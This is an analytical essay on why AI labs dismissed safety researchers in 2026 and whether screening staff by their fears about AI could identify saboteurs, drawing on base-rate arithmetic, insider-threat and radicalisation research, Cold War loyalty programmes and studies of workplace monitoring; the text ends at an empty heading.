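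Whether the investigation was justified depends on why the investigators suspected Greenblatt, which OpenAI has not disclosed. They might have had evidence, such as a detail in The Information's story that only he and a few employees had discussed, in which case asking to see his contacts' messages was an ordinary step. Or they might have reasoned that the article helped the campaign against unreadable models, that Greenblatt was a leader of that campaign, and that his friends inside OpenAI were therefore the likely source. That would be suspicion based on belief and association, even if every later finding about Signal was accurate.

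A mixture of causes seems the most likely explanation for the dismissals of Korbak and Balesni, though not by a wide margin. There was a real leak inquiry, and both men had used an app that OpenAI says it had not approved, but dismissal looks severe for that alone if the company's other complaints were minor. Their connection to an outside safety researcher seems to have brought them under scrutiny, and the argument over METR may have made the company unwilling to let them off with a warning, as it would have done with a colleague. If there was even one serious breach that OpenAI has not described, this explanation would be wrong. There isn't enough evidence to judge Wang's case, because the company has partly disowned the only reason she reports for her dismissal.

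A mixture of explanations also best fits Aschenbrenner's own account, in which he was punished for sharing the document, and more harshly because of the memo. His case offers little evidence that he was suspected because of his beliefs or associations, since the memo asked for tighter security and nothing in his account suggests that investigators picked him for his opinions about extinction. If OpenAI is right that his concerns played no part, his dismissal may have been ordinary leak enforcement. Nobody has described Izmailov's alleged leak, so there is no basis for choosing among the explanations in his case.

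A mixed explanation can fit almost any set of facts, so it is useful only if it predicts something, for example that OpenAI would have kept a well-liked engineer who committed the same breach but had no views on AI safety. OpenAI's disciplinary records could confirm or refute that, but nobody outside the company has seen them.

### How labs have treated other employees

Labs also dismiss people who have no known safety role. In February 2025, Meta said it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and nothing suggested that they were safety researchers. This makes it more believable that labs generally enforce their rules against leaks, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated a product engineer who used Signal to talk to a contractor. OpenAI's dismissal of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, is a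 poor comparison because any employer would dismiss someone it believed had done that.

Izmailov may be the closest comparison to Aschenbrenner inside OpenAI, since he had moved to reasoning research but still lost his job in the same inquiry. If the company had wanted only to remove a troublesome critic, it had no obvious reason to dismiss Izmailov as well. But he had worked with the superalignment team, and without knowing what each man did, we can't tell whether OpenAI treated similar conduct the same way.

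Many outspoken employees have kept their jobs. Hundreds of OpenAI's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", and there are no reports of the company dismissing them in significant numbers. Balesni wrote his proposal with others, but OpenAI is known to have dismissed only the three. thezvi sharply criticises the dismissals but credits OpenAI with having let staff post freely for years. This is strong evidence that OpenAI has no rule excluding people for fearing AI, but weaker evidence about how it treats staff who both criticise the company and work closely with outside organisations. Few employees did both, and OpenAI dismissed two of the most prominent.

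A case at xAI would be a clearer test of retaliation because, by the former employee's account, the dispute is about safety complaints, not secrets. Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and later led work on research tools for its Grok chatbot. He alleges that he became a prominent advocate for safety inside the company and that it dismissed him for raising concerns, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary of one side's claims by the law firm BAM Law. Kim has sued in a California court, which could order xAI to hand over what its managers wrote about him. Similar records from OpenAI would explain the 2026 dismissals better than further public statements from either side.

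### Whether fear of violence played a part

No source connects any of these dismissals with fear of violence. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers mentioned the attack on Altman's home, threats to staff or protest groups when they explained the dismissals. If investigators had asked the researchers about violence, the researchers would have had strong reason to say so, because it would have supported their claim that the company distrusted them unfairly.

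OpenAI also dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov two years before the attack and was already advertising for an insider-risk investigator in early 2024. The later case was much the same, with an internal inquiry, an accusation about sensitive information and a dispute over contact with outside researchers. The leak about Astra is enough to explain why an inquiry began in September 2026.

The attack could still have had an indirect effect by giving OpenAI's security staff more say over whom the company dismisses. The same breach might then have led to a warning in March 2026 but a dismissal in September. Testing this would require knowing who made the final decision about the three researchers, and whether the same person would have been the one to decide before April. OpenAI has said only that there was an investigation, not who decided what to do with its results.

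## How well screening by belief could identify a dangerous employee

If a lab treated strong fear of AI as a warning sign, its security team would flag every employee who showed it. The flags would be useful only to the extent that those employees were dangerous, and that depends mostly on how rare dangerous employees are.

### The arithmetic of a rare danger

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait a screener is looking for, before anyone applies a test. A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous people it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless people it leaves alone. A manager looking at a flagged employee needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really are dangerous. It follows from the other three:

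positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, of whom 500 hold strong safety views. That is 10%, close to the share of Anthropic's staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Suppose also that two of the 500 would sabotage a model if they had the chance and, for now, that nobody else at the lab is dangerous. Flagging everyone with strong safety views would catch both saboteurs, a sensitivity of 100%, and leave alone 4,500 of the 4,998 harmless staff, a specificity of about 90%. But only 2 of the 500 people flagged, or 0.4%, would be dangerous.

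In this example, an employee with strong safety views is ten times as likely as the average employee to be a saboteur, but there is still a 99.6% chance that she is not one. A security officer who remembers only the first figure will greatly overestimate the risk she poses.

A sensible lab would look more closely at these 500 people before dismissing any of them, perhaps through interviews and a review of their access logs. Suppose this follow-up catches 90% of the saboteurs and clears 95% of the harmless employees. On average, 1.8 saboteurs and 24.9 harmless employees would remain under suspicion, so only 6.7% of the remaining suspects would be saboteurs.

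Screening looks more defensible if would-be saboteurs are more common. If there were 20 among the 500 employees instead of 2, the follow-up would still flag 18 of them, along with 24 harmless people, so 43% of those flagged would be saboteurs. For that share to exceed half, about 26 of the 500, or one in 19, would have to be saboteurs.

The lab could also repeat the follow-up. If a second check were just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would raise the 6.7% to about 57%. But the mistakes would probably be related, since a nervous researcher who comes across badly in one interview is likely to do so in the next.

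Suppose the lab also has eight spies or thieves who work for money or for a foreign government. If they hold strong safety views at the same 10% rate as everyone else, the belief flag catches 0.8 of them on average and misses about seven.

The example also assumes that the lab knows what everyone thinks. A saboteur who knew about the screen would have a reason to hide her fears, while honest colleagues kept posting theirs under their own names. If one of the two saboteurs hid her views, the follow-up would be right only about 3.5% of the time.

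### What past saboteurs had in common

Nobody knows whether a real lab has two such people, twenty or none. Research on past insiders can at least show what kind of employee has committed sabotage. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in American organisations between 1996 and 2002. The researchers came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They read court and investigative records, interviewed investigators and employers, and traced each case from the damage back to when the insider first had the idea. They left out cases motivated mainly by money or theft.

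Most of these people were angry about their jobs. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. A particular event or series of events triggered 92% of cases, most often the loss of a job. When they attacked, 59% of the saboteurs no longer worked for the organisation. Dissatisfaction with company policies, the reported motive closest to a safety researcher's objections, was at least part of the motive in 12% of cases.

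This is a reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that fear of AI is the best thing to screen for. The cases are more than twenty years old, and no employer in them was building something that its own staff thought might kill everyone, so employees with that fear might produce a different kind of saboteur. The findings also suggest that dismissing people for their opinions could be dangerous, because dismissal was the event that most often came before an attack.

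Even that inference needs care, because nearly everyone who loses a job leaves without harming anybody. Studies of known offenders make almost any indicator look better than it is. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of the saboteurs had previously come to someone's attention for worrying or inappropriate behaviour, but that behaviour included lateness, arguments with coworkers and poor work, and the study had no comparison group of employees who never sabotaged anything.

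If the made-up lab has ten dangerous employees and 30% of its harmless staff are sometimes late or quarrelsome, a screen for such behaviour would flag eight of the dangerous employees and 1,497 harmless ones. About one in 188 flagged employees would be dangerous. The 80% figure is the share of saboteurs who had behaved badly, but a manager needs to know how likely a badly behaved employee is to be a saboteur, which can't be calculated from a study of saboteurs alone.

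Hindsight adds to the problem, because people who learn that a colleague wiped the company's servers will remember his odd remarks but forget equally odd remarks from someone who did nothing. Saboteurs who gave no sign are also less likely to be caught and therefore less likely to appear in a study. Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that employers may be reluctant to report incidents, and that this limits how far their findings apply to other cases.

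Later work drew on more cases but did not solve this problem. The Software Engineering Institute (2008), the part of Carnegie Mellon that runs CERT, modelled 30 sabotage cases in detail from a pool of 150 insider computer crimes. The model can show how trouble builds up between an employee and an employer, but because all 150 cases were crimes, it can't show how often similar trouble ends without one.

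The best-known framework in the field, the critical-path model, also started from past cases. *Application of Critical Path* argues that many hostile acts by insiders share a set of factors and a similar pattern of behaviour. In this model, a person brings weaknesses to the job, such as a personality disorder or earlier rule-breaking. Stress then adds to the risk, the person begins to behave in worrying ways, and the employer responds badly or not at all.

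In *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security*, the psychologist Eric Shaw reports that more than 2,000 practitioners have trained in the critical pathway model. He calls it a useful heuristic and says its developers never meant it as the definitive approach. They have turned it into a scoring tool that takes about two hours per case and a shorter one that takes 20 minutes. The two give closely matching scores, which shows that the short tool is a good substitute for the long one, but not that either can be used to predict who will do harm.

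Over time, the model has come closer to including beliefs. Shaw describes a newer category, social identity stress, which covers conflicts between an employee's norms and those of the organisation. His example is employees' resentment of public-health measures at work during the pandemic, but a researcher who thinks her lab is behaving recklessly would fit too. Related software checks whether employees' messages express more anger, blame and sense of victimisation than their peers' messages do, and she might well score highly on all three. But Shaw warns that managers can increase the risk by overreacting to harmless associations. An analyst using the model as he describes it would therefore have to count a lab's suspicion of its safety staff as a possible source of danger.

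### How rarely radical opinion leads to violence

Terrorism researchers have studied a similar problem for two decades, because far more people approve of political violence than commit it. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of risk factors, identifies one of the field's central questions as why some radicalised people turn to violence "while the majority remain inert".

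McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, propose two separate pyramids, one ranking people by how extreme their opinions are and the other by what they do, from nothing through legal activism to terrorism. A person can be near the top of one pyramid and at the bottom of the other. Earlier theories often described a staircase or a series of stages, with radical ideas as a step on the way to an attack. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that these theories explain little about the crucial move from opinion to action.

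Two psychologists say that "99 percent of those with radical ideas never act", according to *Understanding political radicalization* by START, a research consortium on terrorism. They add that many people join in radical action without having radical ideas. ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology* gives a rough estimate that about 100,000 American Muslims believed suicide attacks on civilians were often or sometimes justified in defence of Islam, while fewer than 1,000 counted as security threats. A suspected threat has not necessarily acted, so the share of believers who act may be well below 1%.

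In the made-up lab, a rate of 1% would mean that five of the 500 people were dangerous, and about 15% of the people the follow-up flagged would be dangerous. Even 15% is probably too high, because the 1% rate was based on the opinion that killing civilians can be justified, whereas most people who fear AI want treaties, slower development or better research.

*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) measured how common indicators recorded for 125 lone-actor terrorists are among ordinary people, which studies of known offenders leave out. It put versions of those indicators to 2,108 people in Britain, the United States and western Europe. Among those asked directly about the most sensitive subjects, 4.3% admitted to extremist views and 7.2% had met members of an extremist group. In the full sample, 12.8% agreed at least mildly that it was acceptable to use violence to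 achieve their goals.

Several supposed warning signs were reported more often among the public than among the terrorists, including money problems, broken promises, disrespect and relationship trouble. The terrorists more often had criminal convictions, military experience, escalating anger and contact with extremists. Clemmow and colleagues conclude that no single factor predicts violent extremism, and that studies without a comparison group are likely to overpredict it.

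Part of the difference may come from the method. The survey participants reported their own lives, whereas the researchers pieced together the terrorists' lives from court papers and press reports, which seldom mention everyday troubles such as a friend breaking a promise. Such troubles could therefore look rarer among terrorists than they were. The method could also exaggerate the difference in criminal convictions, since courts record them but survey participants may not report theirs.

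Comparing violent people with peaceful ones who share their cause is even more informative. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a 2010 study that compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals. Both groups distrusted the government and hated its foreign policy, but the nonviolent radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, studied at university and held a job. The samples were small, but if the pattern held for AI, a lab that treated protest as a warning sign would be flagging behavior more typical of peaceful people.

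*Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence?*, a post on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, describes a study of 206 jihadist and right-wing extremists in Europe and North America, half of whom had taken part in terrorist violence. Low self-control and access to weapons increased the risk of violence, and raising children reduced it. To the researchers' surprise, belonging to an extremist group or movement also tended to reduce the risk, unless the group insisted that violence was the only way, as Islamic State does. By that logic, membership of a campaign that pledges nonviolence, such as PauseAI US, might be slightly reassuring, but nobody has tested this on AI activists.

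### What happened when governments tried to screen for disloyalty

The polygraph has the longest scientific record of any device for finding disloyal staff, though AI labs have not disclosed using it. It measures physical responses such as heart rate during questioning, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence after the US Department of Energy began using polygraphs to screen employees at its laboratories.

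The National Research Council's committee based its estimates on 57 studies. In the laboratory data, the median accuracy index was 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all 57 studies concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and only four imitated screening. The committee thought accuracy in real screening was almost certainly lower, because broad questions like "Have you ever revealed secrets?" often lack the clear answer that "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has.

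The committee estimated how a better polygraph, with an accuracy index of 0.90, would perform on a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. If examiners set the test to catch most of the spies, it would flag eight of them along with 1,598 loyal employees, and 0.5% of the flags would be correct. If they set it to protect loyal employees, it would flag only 39 of them but miss eight of the ten spies, and 5% of the flags would be correct. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

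Some of the committee's reasons apply to any screen that depends on interviews. Truthful people who belong to a stigmatised group, or whom others already believe guilty, may react in ways that look like lying. A safety researcher who knew that the company distrusted people like her might therefore do worse in an interview than a thief who stayed calm. The committee also worried that the people who posed the most serious threats would have the motive and the means to learn how to beat the test.

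The committee saw some use for the polygraph, because employees who believe it works may confess or behave better, whatever its accuracy, and a spy may decide not to apply. If agencies used it at all, the committee wanted a failed test to lead only to further investigation, never to a decision about someone's job. Doctors often use imperfect tests this way, but they usually have a more accurate test to follow up with, and the committee found no such test to follow a failed polygraph.

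The Energy Department later narrowed its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms. A larger share of the alarms will also be correct if the employees still tested are more likely to be spies, which may be true if they know the most valuable secrets.

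### Threat assessment starts with something a person did

Behavioural threat assessment avoids part of the base-rate problem by examining the handful of people who have done something worrying instead of 500 who hold an opinion. The Secret Service, which helped to develop it, describes it as identifying, assessing and managing the risk that an individual may do harm, before he has the chance. Typically a colleague reports a threat or another alarming act, and a small team finds out whether the person has a target, a plan and the means, and what might calm the situation.

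Some evidence supports paying attention to this kind of conduct. Research described by Leiden University found that radicalised people were more likely than the general population to have expressed a desire to harm others and to have a history of violent crime. In the sabotage cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, 20% of the insiders had made a direct threat. Only one of them made it to the target itself, and the rest told other people. In 31% of cases, someone else, usually a coworker, knew something about the insider's plans. A lab therefore depends on employees who are willing to report what they hear, and a troubled colleague may confide in those who share his fears.

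There is little evidence that threat assessors can predict violence. CREST's *Science of violent extremism risk assessment and management*, from a British centre for security research, notes that the same factor can affect different kinds of violence differently. For example, drinking often comes immediately before domestic violence, but some extremists may have replaced drink with their cause. Checklists designed for jihadists might also mislead assessors about an engineer who fears AI. CREST's *Extremist risk assessment* recommends repeating assessments often and calls for more research on how practitioners use the tools.

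A convincing test would require assessors to score people before anyone knew the outcome, then wait to see what those people did. At the hypothetical lab's rate of two saboteurs per 5,000 staff, researchers would have to follow about 50,000 employees to observe 20 cases. For now, the main advantage of threat assessment is that it starts with a smaller, more concerning group of people, which would help even if the assessors were no better than anyone else at judging character.

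### The best case for considering beliefs

A saboteur who acts from conviction may give no warning other than her beliefs. She might have no debts, no foreign contacts and no quarrel with her manager, and she might never touch a forbidden file before she corrupts a training run. In Keeney and colleagues' study, only 47% of the cases involved overt preparation, such as stealing backup copies, so a lab that waits for misconduct could act too late to prevent sabotage.

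Belief that extinction is near could also weaken ordinary restraints against doing harm. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will kall all eight billion people can calculate 800 million expected deaths, and wrecking a data centre looks trivial by comparison. The document that Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly carried to Sam Altman's home combined a warning of extinction with a call to kill. Prosecutors take that motive seriously, and a security officer has reason to do the same.

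Research on radicalisation gives this view some support. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, which covers 40 countries, treats willingness to use violence for a cause as one of the closest precursors of violent behaviour. It builds on an earlier analysis of 37 factors, 12 of which had moderate to large correlations with that willingness. *More Alike Than Unlike* (2026), which compares violent and nonviolent extremist offenders, lists attitudes, personal history and psychology among the influences on violent behaviour.

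Whether screening is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a saboteur could do. In one of Keeney and colleagues' cases, a system administrator's hidden program deleted the software that ran a manufacturer's production. The company lost more than $10 million, and about 80 people lost their jobs. Suppose a saboteur at the made-up lab would do $10 million in damage, and a confidential review costs $10,000 per person. Reviewing all 500 would cost $5 million and catch 1.8 saboteurs on average, preventing $18 million in damage. The reviews would pay for themselves even if the lab expected only 0.6 saboteurs among the 500. The damage at a frontier lab could be much greater, which would lower that threshold.

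This argument is serious even though most of the flagged people are innocent. Airports also search millions of innocent passengers to find a few dangerous ones. But airports search everyone, and a search takes a few minutes and doesn't affect a passenger's career. A researcher who learns that her employer investigated her for her opinions may leave, and the $10,000 doesn't include the cost of replacing her. The calculation also depends on the assumed number of saboteurs. If only one lab in ten had a single would-be saboteur among its worried staff, the reviews would save an average of $900,000 for every $5 million spent.

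Fear and violence are also less closely linked than the multiplication suggests. An employee who expects catastrophe may doubt that sabotage would prevent it, since wrecking one lab's model might just put a less careful competitor ahead. She may also think that killing or destroying property is wrong whatever the stakes. The 40-country study measured willingness to use violence, which is much narrower than fear of AI. A lab could ask employees directly whether they would use violence, but few would admit it to their employer. If all 5,000 staff answered as frankly as Clemmow and colleagues' participants, and in the same proportions, the lab would flag 640 of them, more than the 500 with strong safety views.

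### Beliefs and conduct on the same numbers

Anyone who argues for considering beliefs has to show that it would work better than looking for suspicious acts. The comparison below uses the made-up lab with all ten dangerous people: two saboteurs who fear AI and eight spies or thieves. It assumes that an alarm for acts such as copying backups without permission flags 47% of them, the share of Keeney and colleagues' cases that involved overt preparation. Everyone flagged then goes through the same follow-up, which catches 90% of the dangerous people it examines and clears 95% of the others.

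| Reason for the flag | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Left after follow-up | Share of those left who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safety views | 2.8 of 10 | 497 | 2.5 dangerous, 24.9 harmless | 9% |
| Suspicious conduct, if 10% of harmless staff set off the alarm | 4.7 of 10 | 499 | 4.2 dangerous, 25.0 harmless | 14% |
| Suspicious conduct, if 2% of harmless staff set off the alarm | 4.7 of 10 | 100 | 4.2 dangerous, 5.0 harmless | 46% |

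Screening by conduct does better than screening by belief even when both flag the same number of harmless people, because it can also catch spies and thieves. The advantage becomes large with a more precise alarm, such as one triggered only by opening a decoy file. The 47% detection rate may be too high, since it comes from known cases of sabotage and a careful spy might leave fewer traces. Even at 30%, though, the conduct-based alarm would find slightly more of the dangerous people than the belief flag.

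The result reverses for the two saboteurs. Flagging by belief and then following up finds 1.8 of them on average, while the conduct-based alarm finds about 0.8. If more than four of the ten dangerous employees were acting out of fear of AI, the belief flag would find more of the ten than the conduct-based alarm. The thefts and alleged bugging that have reached the courts don't suggest that the proportion is that high, although labs have reasons to keep some other cases quiet.

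Considering an employee's beliefs alongside an alarm would hardly change what an investigator should do. In the example with the more precise alarm, an alarm has about a 12% chance of being correct before any follow-up if the person who set it off has strong safety views, and about a 4% chance otherwise. Both figures are high enough to justify checking what happened to the files and far too low to justify dismissing anyone. The difference between them exists only because the example assumes that both saboteurs fear AI. Beliefs become more useful once an investigator has established what someone did and wants to understand why. Someone who copied a safety report might have meant to give it to a journalist, a regulator or a competitor. Asking her why she copied it is a question about a specific incident, the kind that the National Research Council's committee considered less ambiguous than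 a general screening question.

A lab that worries mainly about saboteurs who give no warning could choose whom to check by their access rather than their beliefs. Suppose 500 employees can alter a training run or move model weights, and five of the ten dangerous people are among them. The same follow-up would, on average, find 4.5 of the five and wrongly flag about 25 others. About 15% of the people flagged would be dangerous, compared with 9% under the screen based on belief. Screening by access would also cover the employees who could do the most damage, whatever their motive, and a saboteur could not avoid it by hiding her opinions.

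## What loyalty screening and monitoring have done to scientists and staff

Estimating how many harmless people a lab would flag doesn't measure how the flags affect them or the colleagues who watch. The US government has screened scientists and officials for disloyalty several times since the 1940s, and some of the consequences are on record, as are the cases in which the danger was real.

### Real spies at Los Alamos

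The best historical argument for vetting comes from Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. At least three people there passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave away important information about the plutonium bomb, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied cruder sketches.

All three had communist sympathies, so a test of beliefs could have flagged them. British officials received a report in the 1930s that Fuchs was a communist, but they cleared him. Hall's case suggests that beliefs can matter to security, because he gave secrets away out of worry about a catastrophe. He later explained that he had feared what might happen if the United States alone had the bomb.

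The same test would probably have excluded the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, whose wife and brother had both belonged to the Communist Party. American codebreakers exposed Fuchs through evidence of his conduct when they decrypted Soviet cables describing information he had handed over. He confessed in January 1950, years after the secrets had reached Moscow. An AI lab that took that long to discover a theft of model weights would have no way to get them back.

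Joseph Rotblat, another physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after concluding that Germany was not building a bomb. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that when he asked to leave, security officers had a file suggesting that he planned to take secrets to Soviet-held Poland. He showed that parts of it were false, and the authorities let him go on condition that he kept his real reasons to himself. Both he and Hall had moral doubts about the bomb, but the security officers had suspected Rotblat, who resigned openly, while Hall kept his job.

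### The federal loyalty programmes

In March 1947 President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 9835, which required a loyalty investigation of everyone entering the civilian government and a check on everyone already there. An agency could dismiss an employee if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that he was disloyal. The evidence could be conduct, such as sabotage or espionage, or belief, such as "sympathetic association" with any organisation that the Attorney General had listed as subversive.

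The process began with a search of FBI and other files. If the search turned up anything damaging, the FBI carried out a full investigation, and a loyalty board in the employee's agency heard the case. The employee could bring a lawyer and appeal to a national Loyalty Review Board, but had no right to know who had informed on her. Dorothy Bailey, who worked for the US Employment Service, lost her job on the word of informants whose names even the board did not know. At her hearing, a board member asked whether she had written to the Red Cross to object to the segregation of blood by race. Opposition to segregation was not a criterion, but officials treated it as a sign that an employee might meet one.

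In 1951 Truman lowered the standard for dismissal to "reasonable doubt" about a person's loyalty, and boards reopened cases they had already closed. President Dwight Eisenhower replaced the programme in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450, which required that employing someone be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The order covered drinking, drug use and "sexual perversion" as well as loyalty. Agencies used it to dismiss thousands of gay employees on the theory that they could be blackmailed, as the historian David Johnson recounts in *The Lavender Scare* (2004).

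Under Truman's order, the FBI carried out roughly 26,000 full investigations, and the government dismissed or refused to hire about 560 people on loyalty grounds. *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare* (Storrs, 2015) gives an estimate of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations among the more than five million people screened under the Truman and Eisenhower programmes from 1947 to 1956, or more than four resignations for every dismissal. Some of those who resigned would have left anyway, but a lab that counted only dismissals could easily miss most of the effect of a similar programme.

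The programme caught few spies, if any. Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, told senators in 1950 that checks on about three million people had revealed no cases of espionage. Yet the decrypted cables show that hundreds of Americans had secretly helped Soviet intelligence, some of them in senior government jobs. Many had stopped after defectors exposed their networks in 1945, before the loyalty boards began work. The programme may also have deterred some people from spying, which its records could not show.

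For *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (1952), the psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook interviewed about 70 federal employees about loyalty screening. Some had become careful about which groups they joined and what they discussed. The sample was small, and nobody had interviewed the same people before the federal loyalty program began in 1947. *The Academic Mind* (1958), by Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens, reports a survey of 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges. Nearly half showed signs of apprehension, but fewer had changed what they taught or wrote, so a survey that asks only about fear will overstate how many people have stopped speaking freely.

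A lab that screened its staff for fears about AI would share the main weakness of the federal loyalty programme, which treated people's friends and opinions as substitutes for evidence that they had done something. The lab's screening would have less reach. A federal employee who failed a loyalty check could find most government work closed to her, and private employers often shunned her too, whereas one AI lab has no formal power to keep a researcher out of another. Jan Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an informal blacklist could work with only a few companies taking part.

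### The Oppenheimer hearing

The 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance is the closest precedent for an institution treating policy disagreement as a security risk. After the war, Oppenheimer chaired the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, for technical as well as moral reasons. Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead a few months later.

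In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his communist friends, relatives and donations in the 1930s and 1940s. One accused him of continuing to oppose the hydrogen bomb after Truman had decided to develop it. The charges also covered serious misconduct. In 1943 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he delayed reporting the approach and then lied to security officers about it.

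A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case over four weeks. The FBI had been tapping his phones, including his conversations with his lawyers, and the commission's lawyer used classified documents that the defence could not see. The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about his future work. The physicist Edward Teller, who had pushed for the bomb, testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he trusted more.

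The commission upheld the result by four votes to one, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire. It dropped the argument about the hydrogen bomb and relied on his associations and his untruthfulness. The case began partly as a quarrel over policy but ended with findings about character and past conduct. Those findings were partly true, which makes the case hard to classify. The commission had known about the Chevalier affair for years and had cleared him in 1947, and the facts had hardly changed by 1954, but he had made powerful enemies.

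In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She did so because the process had been biased and had broken the commission's own rules. She did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

An AI lab could repeat this pattern if its managers tolerated an employee's minor breaches until she opposed a product they cared about. But the commission held its hearing during the Cold War, after spies had given the Soviet Union secrets of the bomb, and Oppenheimer admitted to lying about an approach made on behalf of Soviet intelligence. He also kept his main job, as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, because the commission didn't employ him, whereas a lab controls both a researcher's access and her salary. A lab also need not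 hold a hearing, so there may be no transcript that would help others find and correct its mistakes.

### Insider-threat programmes since 2010

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of government documents. President Barack Obama responded in October 2011 by ordering agencies with access to classified networks to set up insider-threat programmes (Executive Order 13587). National standards issued in 2012 required agencies to monitor users of those networks and train staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.

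The new programmes often treated leakers and spies alike. In June 2013 the McClatchy newspapers published a Pentagon document that told staff to regard leaking as "tantamount to aiding the enemies of the United States". HuffPost reported that year on a Pentagon training game that classed an imaginary employee as a high threat, partly because of her travel, her money troubles and her open unhappiness with US foreign policy.

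Obama had signed a separate directive in 2012 forbidding retaliation against intelligence staff who reported wrongdoing through approved channels. The two policies were not always compatible in practice. Senator Chuck Grassley complained in 2014 that FBI officials had walked out of a briefing after congressional staff asked how the bureau's insider-threat programme would protect whistleblowers.

The programmes have also missed obvious conduct. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted classified documents on Discord in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had caught him taking notes from intelligence material and told him to stop, and an Air Force investigation found that some of them deliberately did not report what they knew. Screening him for his beliefs would have added little to this evidence.

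These are the historical programmes that most resemble what labs do now. The tools are similar, and OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from the agencies that use them. The main difference is that a government can point to a classification system, with official markings and some approved routes for complaints, whereas a lab decides for itself what is confidential. Its secrets can include embarrassing facts about its own safety work as well as designs that a competitor would pay for.

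The China Initiative, another government programme, gives a better measure of how suspicion of a whole group affects scientists. The Justice Department ran this campaign against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022 and charged several scientists of Chinese descent, though some of the cases collapsed. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 Chinese-American academics. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and around six in ten had thought about leaving. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and the figure for leaving counts people who considered it, not those who left. The comparison with labs is also imperfect, because safety-motivated employees can hide or change their opinions, while people of Chinese descent cannot hide or change their ancestry. This makes fear harder for a lab to detect, because frightened staff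 may start to sound more cheerful.

### Whether monitoring makes people behave better

Most employees never face a loyalty hearing, but many work under electronic monitoring. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, have measured its effects. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples. Monitored employees were slightly more stressed (a correlation of 0.11), slightly less satisfied (−0.10) and no more productive (−0.01). They also broke rules or otherwise harmed their employer slightly more often (0.09).

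A correlation of 0.09 means that monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the differences in misbehaviour between employees. It also does not show that monitoring causes the misbehaviour, since a company with more theft has more reason to install cameras. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with 23,461 participants and also found more stress and no gain in performance. Employees had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive.

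An experiment comes closer to showing cause. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of Agency*, gave about 200 people tasks on which they could cheat and told some of them they were being monitored. Those people cheated more. The researchers think monitored people felt less responsible for their behaviour, and found a weaker effect among people who thought they were treated fairly. The result may not apply to stealing model weights, which could lead to prison, because cheating on a short task carries little risk.

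Monitoring for a specific offence can work well. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect patterns of theft by waiting staff. Measured theft fell by 22% and weekly revenue rose by about 7%. The software could count only the kinds of theft it recognised, so some waiters may have switched to others, but the rise in revenue suggests a real improvement. For a lab, this evidence favours narrow alarms for acts such as copying model weights over general observation of what employees read and say. None of these studies included frontier researchers, and none tested whether monitoring people because of their beliefs is worse than monitoring everyone.

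### Why employees keep quiet

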